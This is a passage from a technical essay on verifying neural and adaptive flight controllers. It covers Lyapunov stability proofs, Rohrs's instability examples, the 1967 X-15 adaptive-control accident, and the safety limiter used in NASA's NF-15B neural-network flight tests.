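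### The proof for NASA's flight-control network

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System for the F-15 used a learning network called a Dynamic Cell Structure (DCS). A DCS spreads its units over the space of the data, and each new data point moves the nearest unit toward it. The DCS was used to learn how the airplane's actual responses to its controls differed from those that a pre-trained network predicted.

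Yerramalla, Fuller, Cukic and a colleague constructed a Lyapunov function for the DCS network and proved in 2003 that its learning is globally asymptotically stable, meaning that it settles from any starting point. The proof holds as long as the data come from a fixed set of points. Yerramalla's 2005 doctoral dissertation, *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, proves that this and two other kinds of network converge within a bounded time, again for data that do not vary.

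A network with one unit shows why the restriction matters. Let $V$ be the squared distance between the unit and a data point, and let each update move the unit 10% of the way to the point. If the point stays still, $V$ falls by 19% at every update. If the point jumps, $V$ jumps with it, and the proof does not cover that moment. Control-surface damage causes this kind of jump. If the data then stop moving, the proof applies again from the new starting point. Yerramalla also developed a method that predicts how many learning cycles the network needs to return to a stable state after a disturbance of a given size.

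For changing data, the dissertation uses monitoring instead of proof. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues describe four Lyapunov-like functions that a computer evaluates while the network learns. They tested the functions on data from an F-15 simulator, using one of the system's five DCS networks. Each test lasted about 10 seconds at 20 data frames per second, with a failure at frame 100. When the left stabilator, a tail surface, locked at 3 degrees, the functions spiked and then approached zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds. They took longer to approach zero when half of the right aileron was missing.

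Liu and colleagues conclude that the network had accommodated the failure once the functions were near zero. But the functions measure how well the network represents its data, so a value near zero shows that the network has settled, not that its corrections are adequate for flight. Liu and colleagues leave that judgment to the engineer who checks the system against its safety requirements.

### Letting a computer search for the proof

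In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Tiwari uses a computer to search for the Lyapunov function. The user supplies a template with unknown constants, and an algebra program called QEPCAD finds constants that make the proof work for every state. The search is bounded because it covers only functions that fit the template.

Tiwari applied this to a model of a neural flight controller like the F-15's, with unknown damage $f$ and a network correction $L^{\mathsf T}\beta$. For each of the three rotation rates, the template was $V=x_e^2+b\,z^2$, where $x_e$ is the tracking error and $z$ its accumulated sum over time. There were three results:

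- If $(L^{\mathsf T}\beta-f)^2\le1$ at all times, the tracking error always eventually returns to $x_e^2\le1$.
- Without that assumption, the error always eventually comes within $x_e^2\le0.05\,(L^{\mathsf T}\beta-f)^2$, possibly only in the limit of infinite time.
- If the damage and the network's curves $\beta$ both stay constant, the error and the weights together are stable, so the weights stay bounded.

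The first two results hold for any weights, regardless of the learning rule, because they concern how well the conventional controller withstands whatever error the network leaves. "Always eventually" means that the error keeps coming back into the band, while convergence as an acceptance criterion requires it to stay there. Only the third result involves the weight updates. Tiwari calls the assumption of constant $\beta$ strong, because the curves take the airplane's motion and control commands as inputs and change whenever it maneuvers.

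One advantage of the approach is that anyone can check the result. For Tiwari's model,

$$\dot V=-2K_px_e^2+2(b-K_i)\,x_ez+2x_e(L^{\mathsf T}\beta-f),$$

where $K_p$ and $K_i$ are the conventional controller's gains. The middle term can be large and positive unless $b=K_i$. The paper gives $b=10$, but the listed gains make $K_i$ 12.25, 6.25 and 4 for roll, pitch and yaw. The published function therefore fails for all three axes, perhaps because Tiwari gave QEPCAD rounded gains. Setting $b$ to each axis's own $K_i$ repairs the first result. In the second, the factor 0.05 is then enough for roll, but pitch needs 0.08 and yaw 0.125.

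The repaired function also limits how long the error can take to return to the band. On the yaw axis, $V$ falls by at least 3.6 per unit of time while the error is outside the band, so if $V$ starts at 8, the error must return within about 2.2 units. This bound assumes that the network's approximation error stays small, which the learning has to achieve after damage.

Tiwari also examined recursive least squares, the learning method in a related controller. If the inputs carry no information about the unknown parameters, the estimates never improve. With 0.1% random variation in the inputs, the estimates were still 10% wrong after 10,000 iterations, which would take 125 seconds at 80 updates a second. Tiwari found almost the same uninformative inputs in the flight-control model. Multiplying the data by a large constant sped up convergence.

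### Proofs for deep networks that learn online

In the proofs so far, the output is a weighted sum of fixed curves. A deep network also learns the curves, so its weights multiply one another and the simple cancellation no longer works.

*Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (Patil, 2026) studies networks that learn how a machine's state changes and are updated from recent or stored stretches of data. The gradient splits into a part that reduces the weight error and a remainder with known bounds, which makes a Lyapunov proof possible. For the first of the paper's methods, the weight error shrinks exponentially until it is within a final bound. The theorem assumes that the machine's state already stays bounded, that the effect of the controls is known, and that the approximation error is bounded. It applies to learning the dynamics of a machine that another controller keeps stable, so it does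 not establish that a control loop using the learned model is stable.

The final bound is also very wide. If $\bar\theta$ is the assumed limit on the size of the ideal weights, the theorem's conditions make the bound larger than $2\bar\theta$, while projection alone keeps the error within $2\bar\theta$ plus a small margin. Patil acknowledges that no method can narrow down the weights further without excitation, and proves a better rate when excitation is present. In simulations of four machines with noisy velocity measurements, the method that replays stored data had the lowest median prediction error on three, which is better evidence of usefulness than the general bound.

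*End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems*, by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), makes the stronger claim that the whole learning process is asymptotically stable in a network with many layers. Because many sets of weights can give the same output, the paper needs further assumptions to show that the weights converge. These are persistent excitation, damping of the weights, strictly monotonic activation functions, and layers whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs.

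These conditions are demanding. A layer that compresses its input, as the paper's prediction model does, can meet the last one only if the inputs occupy a correspondingly small part of the input space. The damping resembles sigma-modification and has a similar drawback. When the weights in the paper's update laws stop changing, the damping must balance the error signal, so the error can be zero only if the weights are also zero. Before relying on the proof, an assessor would need to see how it deals with this.

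*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (Li and van Kampen, 2025) studies a problem closer to flight. Its networks learn in simulation to control an aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, with a penalty on abrupt commands. The weight of that penalty changes during learning, but the analysis of ultimate boundedness assumes a constant weight. The analysis also assumes complete, noise-free measurements and persistent excitation, which the simulation supplies by adding a probing signal to the control input. A further assumption is that the controller eventually learns the correct sign of each control's effect. Li and van Kampen check this in simulation and warn that a wrong sign early in learning can push the network's updates in the wrong direction. They say that practical use would require carefully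 assessing the assumptions.

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that keeps a drone away from obstacles without needing the learning to converge. A network learns how wind or a payload changes the drone's motion, and a statistical method called conformal prediction estimates a range for the network's error. The controller then chooses the command closest to the desired one that is safe for every error in that range. While the network's predictions are still poor, the range is wide and the drone stays farther from obstacles. The controller acts 100 times a second, although the network updates only twice a second. With this controller, a 38-gram quadrotor flew past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 meters per second.

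The guarantee holds only with a certain probability and depends on assumptions about how smoothly the machine's behavior varies. An assessor would have to ask whether that probability applies to each control step or to the whole flight. If each step independently had a 0.1% chance of an error outside the range, a controller running 100 steps a second would have a 99.8% chance of at least one such error within a minute. The approach also needs a cautious command that is safe for the whole range of errors, and a badly damaged airplane may have no such command.

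## How slow or oscillating learning fails in a control loop

A stability proof applies to a learning controller only while its assumptions hold, and even a provably stable controller can learn too slowly to save the machine. The table lists nine ways learning can go wrong during operation and the sign of each that an engineer would see in flight or in simulation.

| Failure | Mechanism | Visible sign |
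|---|---|---|
| Late correction | The deviation grows faster than learning can remove it | A smooth departure from the command |
| Overshooting weights | A high adaptation gain pushes the weights past their target | Weights and commands swing, faster at higher gain |
| Lost delay margin | A high learned gain acts through a late command | Oscillation that grows once the gain passes a limit |
| Drift and burst | A persistent disturbance moves the weights a little at every update | Good tracking for minutes or hours, then sudden oscillation |
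| Excited vibration | Commands reach frequencies that the design model leaves out | Shaking at a frequency of the structure or the actuators |
| Pilot against controller | Both correct the same error | Oscillation that stops when the pilot lets go |
| Switching transient | Starting, stopping or restarting changes the gains at once | A jerk in the commands at that moment |
| Forgetting | New data replace what the controller learned earlier | Poor control on return to a familiar condition |
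| Chattering commands | The network's output changes too steeply near zero error | Commands that change sign many times a second |

### Correction that arrives too late

In the one-gain loop from the Lyapunov proof, with growth rate $a$, adaptation gain $g$ and a learned gain $k$ that starts at zero, the deviation $x$ peaks at $\sqrt{x_0^2+a^2/g}$. With $a=1$ and a starting deviation of 1 degree, the peak is 10 degrees for $g=0.01$ and 32 degrees for $g=0.001$. The deviation eventually returns to zero in both cases, but an airplane that can recover only from deviations below 16 degrees would be lost in the second.

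To keep the peak below $x_{\max}$, the developers need

$$g \ge \frac{a^2}{x_{\max}^2-x_0^2}.$$

For the 16-degree limit and $a=1$, the minimum is about 0.004. Damage that doubles $a$ quadruples this minimum.

Late adaptation can also leave a gain too high. One of the three X-15 rocket planes, which NASA and the U.S. Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, had an adaptive control system. It adjusted one gain each for pitch, roll and yaw, without a neural network. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the system raised each gain until the loop began a small, steady oscillation, called a limit cycle, and then adjusted the gain to keep that oscillation below a set size. The gain at which the oscillation begins is called the critical gain.

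At high altitude, the control surfaces had almost no air to push against, so the gains rose to their maximum. The gains should have fallen during the descent as the surfaces became effective again. But slack in the mechanical linkage kept small movements from reaching the surfaces, so there was no oscillation for the device to measure. The gains stayed far above critical until a disturbance was large enough to take up the slack.

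### Weights that overshoot

In Lavretsky's example of a tracking error $e$ and a parameter error $\theta$, adding an adaptation gain $g$ and holding the input at 1 gives $\dot e=-e+\theta$ and $\dot\theta=-g\,e$. The solutions are proportional to $e^{st}$, where

$$s^2+s+g=0,\qquad s=-\tfrac12\pm i\sqrt{g-\tfrac14}\quad\text{for } g>\tfrac14 .$$

Above $g=1/4$, raising the gain makes the errors oscillate faster but not shrink faster. They take nine seconds to fall to 1%, and in that time they complete about one oscillation with $g=1$ and about fifteen with $g=100$. They oscillate because the parameter keeps moving until the tracking error is zero, and by then it has passed its target.

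The loop that oscillates faster is also much more sensitive to delay. The loop with $g=1$ stays stable when corrections reach the machine up to 1.15 seconds late, but the loop with $g=100$ becomes unstable if they are more than 0.010 seconds late. At 80 updates a second, one update takes 0.0125 seconds, so a delay of a single update would make the loop with $g=100$ unstable.

### Less room for delay

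A high gain still costs delay margin after learning has finished. Suppose the one-gain loop has stopped learning, its gain $k$ is fixed, and each command arrives $\tau$ seconds late:

$$\dot x(t)=a\,x(t)-k\,x(t-\tau).$$

At the edge of stability the deviation oscillates with constant size, so we can try $x=\cos\omega t$. This satisfies the equation only if $k\cos\omega\tau=a$ and $k\sin\omega\tau=\omega$. Squaring and adding the two conditions gives $\omega=\sqrt{k^2-a^2}$, and therefore

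$$\tau_{\max}=\frac{\arccos(a/k)}{\sqrt{k^2-a^2}} .$$

The table applies this to two runs of the loop with $a=1$ and a starting deviation of 1.

| Adaptation gain $g$ | Time until $x$ stays below 0.05 | Final gain $k$ | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 s | 2.41 | 0.52 s |
| 100 | 0.38 s | 11.05 | 0.13 s |

The faster learner tolerates a quarter of the delay that the slower one does. No choice of $k$ can raise the delay margin above $1/a$, which is about 1.4 times the time the deviation takes to double. An airplane whose deviation doubles every quarter of a second therefore needs corrections within 0.36 seconds, even if the controller has learned the ideal gain.

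A delay during learning does the same harm as the actuator lag in the Lyapunov example. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the loop is stable only if $k$ stays below 7.2. In a simulation with $g=1$, $k$ ends near 2.9 and the loop settles, but with $g=100$, $k$ reaches 24.6 before the first command takes effect.

For worse damage there may be no usable adaptation gain. Suppose $a$ is 3 instead of 1, the delay is still 0.2 seconds, and the deviation must not exceed four times its starting value of 1. The limit on the deviation requires $g$ to be at least 0.6, and the delay requires the final gain to stay below 6.06. But even without the delay's effect on learning, $g=0.6$ leads to a final gain of 6.10, and a larger $g$ leads to a higher one. The designers would have to shorten the delay or change the learning rule.

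Some delays appear only when commands are large. The X-15's surface actuators could move at no more than 26 degrees per second. A command that swings 5 degrees either way at 10 radians per second requires the surface to move at up to 50 degrees per second, so the surface falls behind. In the X-15 simulator, the airplane followed a small roll command closely, but a large one drove the actuators to their limit and the response strayed far from the command, so a test with small commands would not have revealed the problem.

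### Slow drift and sudden instability

In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs, a researcher at MIT, used a simple simulated machine to challenge new global stability proofs for adaptive control. He presented versions of the argument at conferences for several years before publishing the full case with Valavani and colleagues in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985).

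The machine's output $y$ responds to a command $u$ according to

$$y=\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\,u .$$

The designers know only the first factor, a simple response with a time constant of one second. Their model omits the second factor, a well-damped lag about fifteen times faster. The controller computes $u=k_r r-q\,y$ from the desired value $r$ and the measured output $y$, and it learns the gains $k_r$ and $q$, which start at 1.14 and 0.65. A standard stability test gives an upper limit on $q$ of 17.03 for the full machine. The designers' model has no upper limit, so their theory gives them no reason to stop $q$ from growing.

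The table gives the main results. The disturbances are errors added to the output.

| Desired value $r$ | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3+1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | Unstable within 20 s |
| $0.3+2.0\sin 8t$ | none | No instability |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | Unstable within about 70 s |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | Output appears to settle, then instability within about 9 min |
| 0 | constant 3 | Output settles for a long time, then instability within about 19 min |

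With its starting gains, the machine responds half a cycle late at 16.1 radians per second, so each correction arrives with the wrong sign and adds to the error.

The slower failures come from the learning rule, which multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds up the products. A disturbance in the output enters both the error and the signal. If both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, with amplitudes $A$ and $C$ and phase difference $\varphi$, the product of the two waves averages $\tfrac12 AC\cos\varphi$, and the gain drifts by that amount every second. If $A$ and $C$ both stayed at 0.1 and the waves were in phase, the gain would drift by 0.005 per second, or 18 per hour, enough to pass the limit of 17.03.

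Rohrs and colleagues found this drift with every constant command and every disturbance frequency they tried. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the controlled output. By that rule, a disturbance a tenth as large as in the second-to-last run would take a hundred times as long to cause instability, up to about 15 hours. A ten-hour test might therefore end with the tracking error small and steady and the gain most of the way to its limit, a problem that only a record of the gains would show. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that designers should use such algorithms only where they can guarantee stable control some other way, for instance by switching to a proven backup controller.

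### The replies to Rohrs

The journal printed a commentary by Karl Johan Åström, a control theorist at Lund, directly after the paper. He accepted the simulations but thought that the infinite growth of the learning rule's output explained only part of the problem. He thought the main cause was poor excitation, because a constant command contains enough information to determine one parameter and the controller had to learn two.

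The example supports his claim. For a constant $r$, the output settles at the desired value whenever $k_r=q+0.5$. The pair $k_r=1.5$, $q=1$ satisfies this, and so does $k_r=17.5$, $q=17$, which is on the verge of instability. Both pairs give the same steady tracking error, so a small disturbance can push the gains along the line between them.

A sine-wave command determines both gains and removes the line. Åström added that the command must be slow enough and large enough to outweigh the fast inputs and the noise. His common-sense rule was "don't fit a model to bad data." If the designers cannot choose the command, he suggested monitoring the excitation and either adding small variations or switching the learning off when the data are poor.

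Rohrs and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They agreed that excitation can help, but noted that the inputs that destabilized their machine already counted as sufficiently exciting by the usual measure. The excitation must be at low frequencies, and the disturbance it can overcome may be extremely small. The same year, Rohrs, Stein and Åström (1985) took up the subject together in *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control*.

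The other main remedy is to bound the gains. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used a smooth form of projection to prove robustness to unmodeled dynamics for linear machines whose full state the controller can measure. When a gain reaches its limit, the loop behaves like an ordinary linear loop, and standard methods apply. In Rohrs's machine, a limit of 10 on $q$ would prevent the slow failures, if the designers knew enough to choose that limit.

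Nguyen and Jacklin base their proposed improvements to neural flight controllers on optimal estimation. An optimal estimator such as the Kalman filter sets the size of each correction according to the noise in the measurement and the uncertainty of the current estimate, while the rules above use one fixed gain. Adjusting the corrections this way reduces the response to bad data but does not supply missing information, so the Kalman filter in Jacklin's helicopter runs still needed added variations.

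### Shaking the structure

Airframes bend and vibrate at natural frequencies, and a controller that responds strongly at one of them can amplify the vibration. The usual symptom is shaking at a natural frequency that hardly changes with the pilot's commands. An adaptive controller is especially prone to this problem because adaptation may raise its gain in flight above any value the engineers chose.

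The X-15 team ran into this problem shortly before the adaptive system's first flight. On another flight, the basic control system had made the horizontal tail surfaces resonate, even though its gains were much lower than the adaptive system's. The adaptive system would clearly do worse, so the team added a deep notch filter, which blocks signals in a narrow band of frequencies. The filter delayed the remaining signals, and the delay caused limit cycles. A filter with less delay let more of the signal through at the structural frequencies. The team found an acceptable compromise only after lowering both the maximum and the minimum gain.

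Each remedy used up some of the margin another needed. Filtering out vibration reduces the delay margin, and lowering the maximum gain reduces the adaptive system's authority in thin air, where the pilot needs it most.

### Pilots and learning controllers

A pilot is also a feedback controller, who senses by eye and responds after a reaction delay. If the pilot and the learning controller both correct the same deviation, their gains add. If the one-gain loop has learned $k=2.41$ and the pilot corrects just as strongly through the same delay, the combined gain is 4.83, and the delay margin falls from 0.52 to 0.29 seconds. Each would be stable alone, but together they may oscillate, which engineers call a pilot-induced oscillation. Emami and colleagues report a tendency toward it in roll during NASA's F-15 tests with control-surface faults.

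Pilots can also disturb the adaptation. The X-15's gain device detected limit cycles by measuring movement in the control system, and vigorous stick movements could resemble a limit cycle. The gains then dropped, and the airplane responded less precisely just when the pilot was working hardest. Noise, turbulence and rapid airplane motions had the same effect. Very large commands caused the opposite, more dangerous error. They saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation from the device, and the gain rose above critical.

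The controller sometimes moved the pilot's stick. On the ground simulator, the electronic servos moved faster than the surface actuators could follow, and the linkage carried the difference back to the cockpit as shaking. The engineers slowed the servos to roughly the actuators' speed and made the gain drop faster, which essentially eliminated the shaking.

Good compensation can also hide information from the pilot. The adaptive X-15 canceled the change in trim that normally follows when a pilot extends the landing gear, and its pilots missed having that confirmation. After leveling out for landing, they had to push on the stick, while pilots of the other two X-15s had to pull. Some trimmed the nose down beforehand to restore a familiar feel. NASA attributes most of these differences to the way the stick commanded a rate of rotation, not to the adaptation. A neural network that cancels the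 effects of damage could still mask the damage in a similar way, and the pilot might not learn how badly the airplane is damaged until the controls reach their limits.

### Switching, restarting and forgetting

Rohrs and colleagues recommended a backup controller, but switching to it is itself a disturbance. Suppose a learned gain of 11 acts on a deviation of 0.5 degrees and the system switches to a backup with a gain of 2.4. The command jumps from 5.5 to 1.2 degrees, which an X-15 actuator would need about a sixth of a second to follow. The deviation then starts to grow if the backup's gain is below $a$ because the designers chose it for an undamaged machine.

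Restarting is harder if the computer has lost the learned values. If a reboot resets $k$ to zero at that same deviation, with $a=1$ and $g=1$, the deviation grows to 1.12 degrees before the controller has relearned enough to reduce it. Such a restart can also bring back the early wrong-sign updates that Li and van Kampen warn of, because their controller starts with an estimate of zero for the effect of each control.

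At high altitude, where the X-15's control surfaces could not turn the airplane, its control system engaged small rockets based on the gains. A sharp movement of the stick could lower a gain so far that the rockets disengaged until the gain recovered. The engineers filtered the pilot's slow, large movements out of the signal that set the gain, and changed the logic so that brief dips in gain no longer disengaged the rockets.

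Many learning controllers are designed to forget old data. Li and van Kampen's estimator multiplies the weight of old data by a factor slightly below one at every update, so that it can adapt as the aircraft changes. With a factor of 0.99 and 80 updates a second, data lose half their influence in 0.86 seconds. After ten seconds, their weight is 0.03% of what it was, so a controller that has adapted to cruise retains almost nothing from the climb.

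The same arithmetic makes calm flight risky. The estimator keeps a matrix $P$ that expresses its uncertainty and scales its corrections, and updates it by

$$P_k^{-1}=\rho P_{k-1}^{-1}+X_{k-1}X_{k-1}^{\mathsf T},$$

where $\rho$ is the forgetting factor and $X$ contains the latest changes in state and command. If nothing changes, $X$ is zero and $P$ grows by a factor of $1/\rho$ at each update. With $\rho=0.99$, ten quiet seconds multiply $P$ by about 3,100. The first gust or burst of sensor noise then causes a far larger correction than it would have ten seconds earlier, and the commands jump with the estimate. A limit on $P$ or a pause in learning during calm flight prevents this, but like the switch in the helicopter controller it needs a threshold that suits the noise.

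### Commands that change sign many times a second

Freezing a network removes the failures of ongoing learning, but the network may still have learned to react too strongly to small errors. When the tracking error wavers slightly near zero, such a network can command a strong correction one way and then the other. Li and van Kampen cite three examples: a controller that learned online on a model of the F-16 fighter, and quadrotor and spacecraft-docking controllers that learned entirely offline.

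Suppose a policy's command to a control surface flips between plus and minus 5 degrees at each of 80 updates a second. A surface with a maximum speed of 26 degrees per second moves only about a third of a degree between updates, so it shakes back and forth at full speed. This wears out the actuator and leaves it little capacity to respond to a real command, even though the average tracking error may still look excellent.

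This is a failure of trained-model stability, which developers can improve directly by limiting, during training, how steeply the network's output changes with its input. Li and van Kampen think this takes too much computation for a controller that learns in flight, so they penalize abrupt commands instead. In their simulations, the learner controlled more smoothly, tracked better and oscillated less with the penalty than without it. Too heavy a penalty would make the controller respond too late, which is the first problem in the table.

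Adding a low-pass filter to the output of a trained network is simpler, but the filter delays every command. Li and van Kampen cite quadrotor work in which filtering a trained policy left oscillations that never died out. They keep the filter on during training, so the network learns to control the machine with the filter's delay.

### The loss of an X-15 in 1967

On November 15, 1967, the X-15 with the adaptive system broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Air Force Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the first and only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The adaptive system was one of several factors.

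According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the chain of events began with an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment, which spread into the guidance and control systems. The accident board found that Adams lost control through a combination of distraction, misreading his instruments and possible vertigo. It added that the disturbance had degraded the control system and increased his workload. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports two of the board's recommendations, both concerning the pilot's orientation: a heading indicator in the control room and medical screening of future X-15 pilots for vertigo.

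On Adams's flight, the adaptive system mattered most after the X-15 came out of a high-altitude spin. The airplane used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so a pitch oscillation that drove them at full speed left no capacity for roll control. This had briefly made the airplane uncontrollable in roll on two earlier flights. In one such incident, the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above critical, and a modest pitch command combined with some roll command started the oscillation. According to NASA's 1971 report, the resulting loss of damping and control on Adams's flight let the motions continue until the forces exceeded the strength of the structure.

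The adaptive device therefore did not cause the spin, but the saturated control system removed a chance to recover from it. The adaptation was only partly to blame for the saturation, because any controller with a high fixed gain, shared surfaces and slow actuators could saturate in the same way. The adaptation added to the problem because it could let the gain stay far above what the airplane could tolerate. The system otherwise performed well over 65 flights, and pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere. NASA later borrowed concepts from the system for the Space Launch System rocket.

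Engineers knew about the limit cycle before the accident and considered it harmless within its own subsystem. Jeb Orr, one of the engineers who reexamined the accident, told NASA (2015) that it caused an accident "because it was coupled with other failures." A test of the gain device alone, in normal flight and with normal electrical power, could not have exposed that combination. To expose it, testers would have had to start the simulation in a violent upset at high altitude, with the gains at their maximum and the electrical system already disturbed.

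## The NASA F-15 flight tests: limiting the network instead of proving convergence

Almost forty years after the X-15 accident, NASA flew a piloted fighter with a neural network that changed its own weights in flight. The Intelligent Flight Control System program aimed to help pilots control a damaged airplane. Its engineers relied mainly on limits on the network's output to justify flying with a pilot aboard.

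### The airplane, the networks and the simulated failures

The test airplane was a heavily modified F-15 with canards, which are small movable surfaces ahead of the wing. Four redundant flight control computers moved its control surfaces, with no mechanical backup. According to the hobby site Skytrailer, an earlier NASA project used the airplane from 1996 to 1999, and the program's flights resumed in December 2002.

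The first generation of the system used the Dynamic Cell Structure (DCS) networks described earlier and relied on a program that estimated in real time how the airplane responded to its controls.

The second generation, which flew with learning switched on in 2006, did not try to identify what had changed. A conventional controller used a simplified model of the airplane to calculate surface movements, and ordinary feedback corrected the remaining error. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added their own corrections. As Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, explain, each network's output was a weighted sum of signals such as the pilot's commands and the feedback error. The three had only 23 weights in total. Every 0.0125 seconds, each weight $W$ changed by

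$$\Delta W=-G\,\big(U\,B+L\,|U|\,W\big)\,dt ,$$

where $U$ is the error signal, $B$ the input that the weight multiplies, $G$ the adaptation gain and $L$ the strength of a leak. This is the e-modification rule from the section on Lyapunov proofs. The engineers also capped the size of each weight and added dead zones, so that the networks ignored errors below a threshold. They set each threshold at 120% of the errors that moderately aggressive maneuvers produced in the simulator.

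The team simulated two kinds of failure in flight. In one, the flight computer locked the left stabilator, half of the horizontal tail, at its trim position (its setting for steady flight) or 2 or 4 degrees from it. A pitch command then produced half the usual pitching force and a strong roll. In the other, the computer reduced the gain that sets how far the canards move as the angle of attack changes. The airplane is unstable if the canards stay still. The gain went down in steps from its normal value of 1 to −0.5, at which the canards moved the wrong way.

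### An inconclusive proof

Burken and Larson (2009), in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, report that the project tried to prove stability with Lyapunov methods as part of its validation, but the result "was not conclusive." Three months later, Burken, Larson and others stated in another report that a Lyapunov proof guarantees that the tracking error and the network weights stay bounded. Neither document explains the difference. A likely explanation is that the proof covers an idealized version of the controller and the team could not extend it to the real airplane, with its dead zones, weight limits and slow actuators.

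Even a complete proof about the learning rule would not have covered a computer that stopped executing the rule. The networks ran on a single research computer with no redundancy, and the team assumed that its output could go "hard over" at any time, suddenly commanding a large control-surface movement and holding it. Burken and Larson note that validation would have been a different task with two redundant research computers.

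The team therefore designed for the worst command the research computer could send, whatever the network had learned. It set three acceptance limits:

- The vertical acceleration may not change by more than 2 g.
- The lateral acceleration may not change by more than 0.5 g.
- The load on the structure may not exceed 80% of the design limit load, the largest load the airframe should meet in service.

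The pilots asked for the two acceleration limits, which apply to the transient when the network disengages. None of the three limits refers to weights, convergence or time.

In one piloted simulator test with no failure present, four of the yaw network's weights grew throughout each run, and the yaw command grew with them. Larson and colleagues report that the weights stayed far below one. When the pilot disengaged the network, the lateral acceleration changed by at most 0.08 g, and the team accepted the result. The result would have failed a criterion that required the weights to settle. The team's decision was reasonable for short test runs, but a controller that stays on for hours could drift much further.

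### The floating limiter

The team's first safety monitor compared the airplane's motion with fixed limits, such as a maximum angle of attack and roll rate, and returned control to the conventional laws if any limit was exceeded. In a simulated pitch-up hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, which was too late because the airplane's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the monitor never disengaged the network because the lateral acceleration stayed below its limit.

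The engineers then built a monitor that checks the network's commands instead of the airplane's motion. This floating limiter ran in the redundant flight control computers and checked the pitch, roll and yaw commands 80 times a second:

1. It places a window around the current command. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the actuators can move.
2. The window keeps trying to center itself on the command, but it can move only at a set drift rate.
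3. If the command moves in one direction long enough to reach the edge of the window, the limiter holds it at the edge, where it can move no faster than the drift rate. The limiter also signals the network to stop learning.
4. A persistence counter starts at the same moment. If the command stays at the edge until the counter runs out, the limiter disengages the network.
5. Fixed range limits lie outside the window. A command that reaches one disengages the network immediately.
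6. On disengagement, control passes to the conventional laws over one second, so that the surfaces do not jump.

The table lists the constants that Larson and colleagues give for a stabilator locked at its trim position. The commands are angular accelerations.

| Constant | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window size (deg/s²) | 200 | 52 | 0.10 |
| Drift rate before a failure (deg/s³) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
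| Drift rate for 3 seconds after a failure (deg/s³) | 150 | 50 | 0.03 |
| Drift rate after that (deg/s³) | 500 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Persistence time (s) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Range limit (deg/s²) | 775 | 300 | 0.2 |

Suppose the pitch network's command is near zero when the research computer fails and the command jumps to the maximum. If the window extends 52 deg/s² to either side, the limiter stops the command at the edge of the window and lets it rise by only 0.1 deg/s² over the next eight checks (0.10 seconds). The limiter then disengages the network, and the command fades out. The range limit alone would have let the command reach 300 deg/s².

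A command that rises more slowly than the drift rate never reaches the edge of the window, so after a failure the pitch command could climb from zero to its range limit in 3.3 seconds without starting the counter. The limiter also does not respond to oscillation inside the window. Larson and colleagues accept this because such commands don't persist in one direction long enough to cause trouble. That reasoning holds for structural loads, but the oscillation may still be a problem for a pilot trying to fly precisely.

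The drift rates also depend on information that would not be available after real damage. The second-generation network could work without identifying the failure, but the team set its limiter's drift rates separately for each type and size of failure. The team also knew when each failure began because its own computer caused it. After unexpected damage, the limiter would stay at its tightest setting until something detected the failure. Before then, a pitch correction that quickly grew beyond 52 deg/s² would trip the limiter within a tenth of a second, when the pilot needed the correction most.

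### Loads and disengagements

Structural loads needed separate attention because the controller compensates for a failed surface by moving others to unusual positions. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that after the left stabilator locked 4 degrees from trim, the right stabilator moved 3 degrees further to hold the nose steady. The ailerons moved from almost level to about 5 or 6 degrees in opposite directions to stop the roll.

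To test the limiter, the engineers simulated demanding maneuvers, such as 4 g turns and 3 g rolls, and inserted a hardover at a different half-second point in each run, so a 20-second maneuver needed 40 runs. In steady flight with the canard gain at −0.5 and the limiter on, a hardover raised the vertical acceleration from 1 g to about 2.5 g, a change within the 2 g limit. Without the limiter, the acceleration reached 11 g, and the predicted loads on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of the design limit.

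If the simulation predicted loads above 80%, the team did not fly the condition unless the scripted stick movements seemed partly responsible. In that case, the engineers repeated the runs with recorded pilot inputs and flew the condition if the loads stayed within 80%. They did the same when the limiter tripped too readily with the largest failures, because a human pilot, unlike a script, compensates for the airplane's behavior. Using recorded inputs made the simulation more realistic, but it made the evidence depend on future pilots flying much like the recorded ones.

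Burken and Larson also describe a loads monitor that would estimate the load at 40 points on the structure and disengage the network if any estimate exceeded its design limit. This monitor did not run on board during the 2006 flights. Bomben and colleagues tried to install the loads model in the flight control computer, but it needed too much memory, so they used it to predict loads before each flight and displayed its results in the control room during the flight. They later concluded that it was also not accurate enough for an onboard monitor, since they had to adjust its limits after comparing it with measured loads. The 2006 flights kept to conditions with predicted loads below 70% of the design limit. Measured loads mostly stayed below 70% too, but those on the ailerons occasionally reached 84%.

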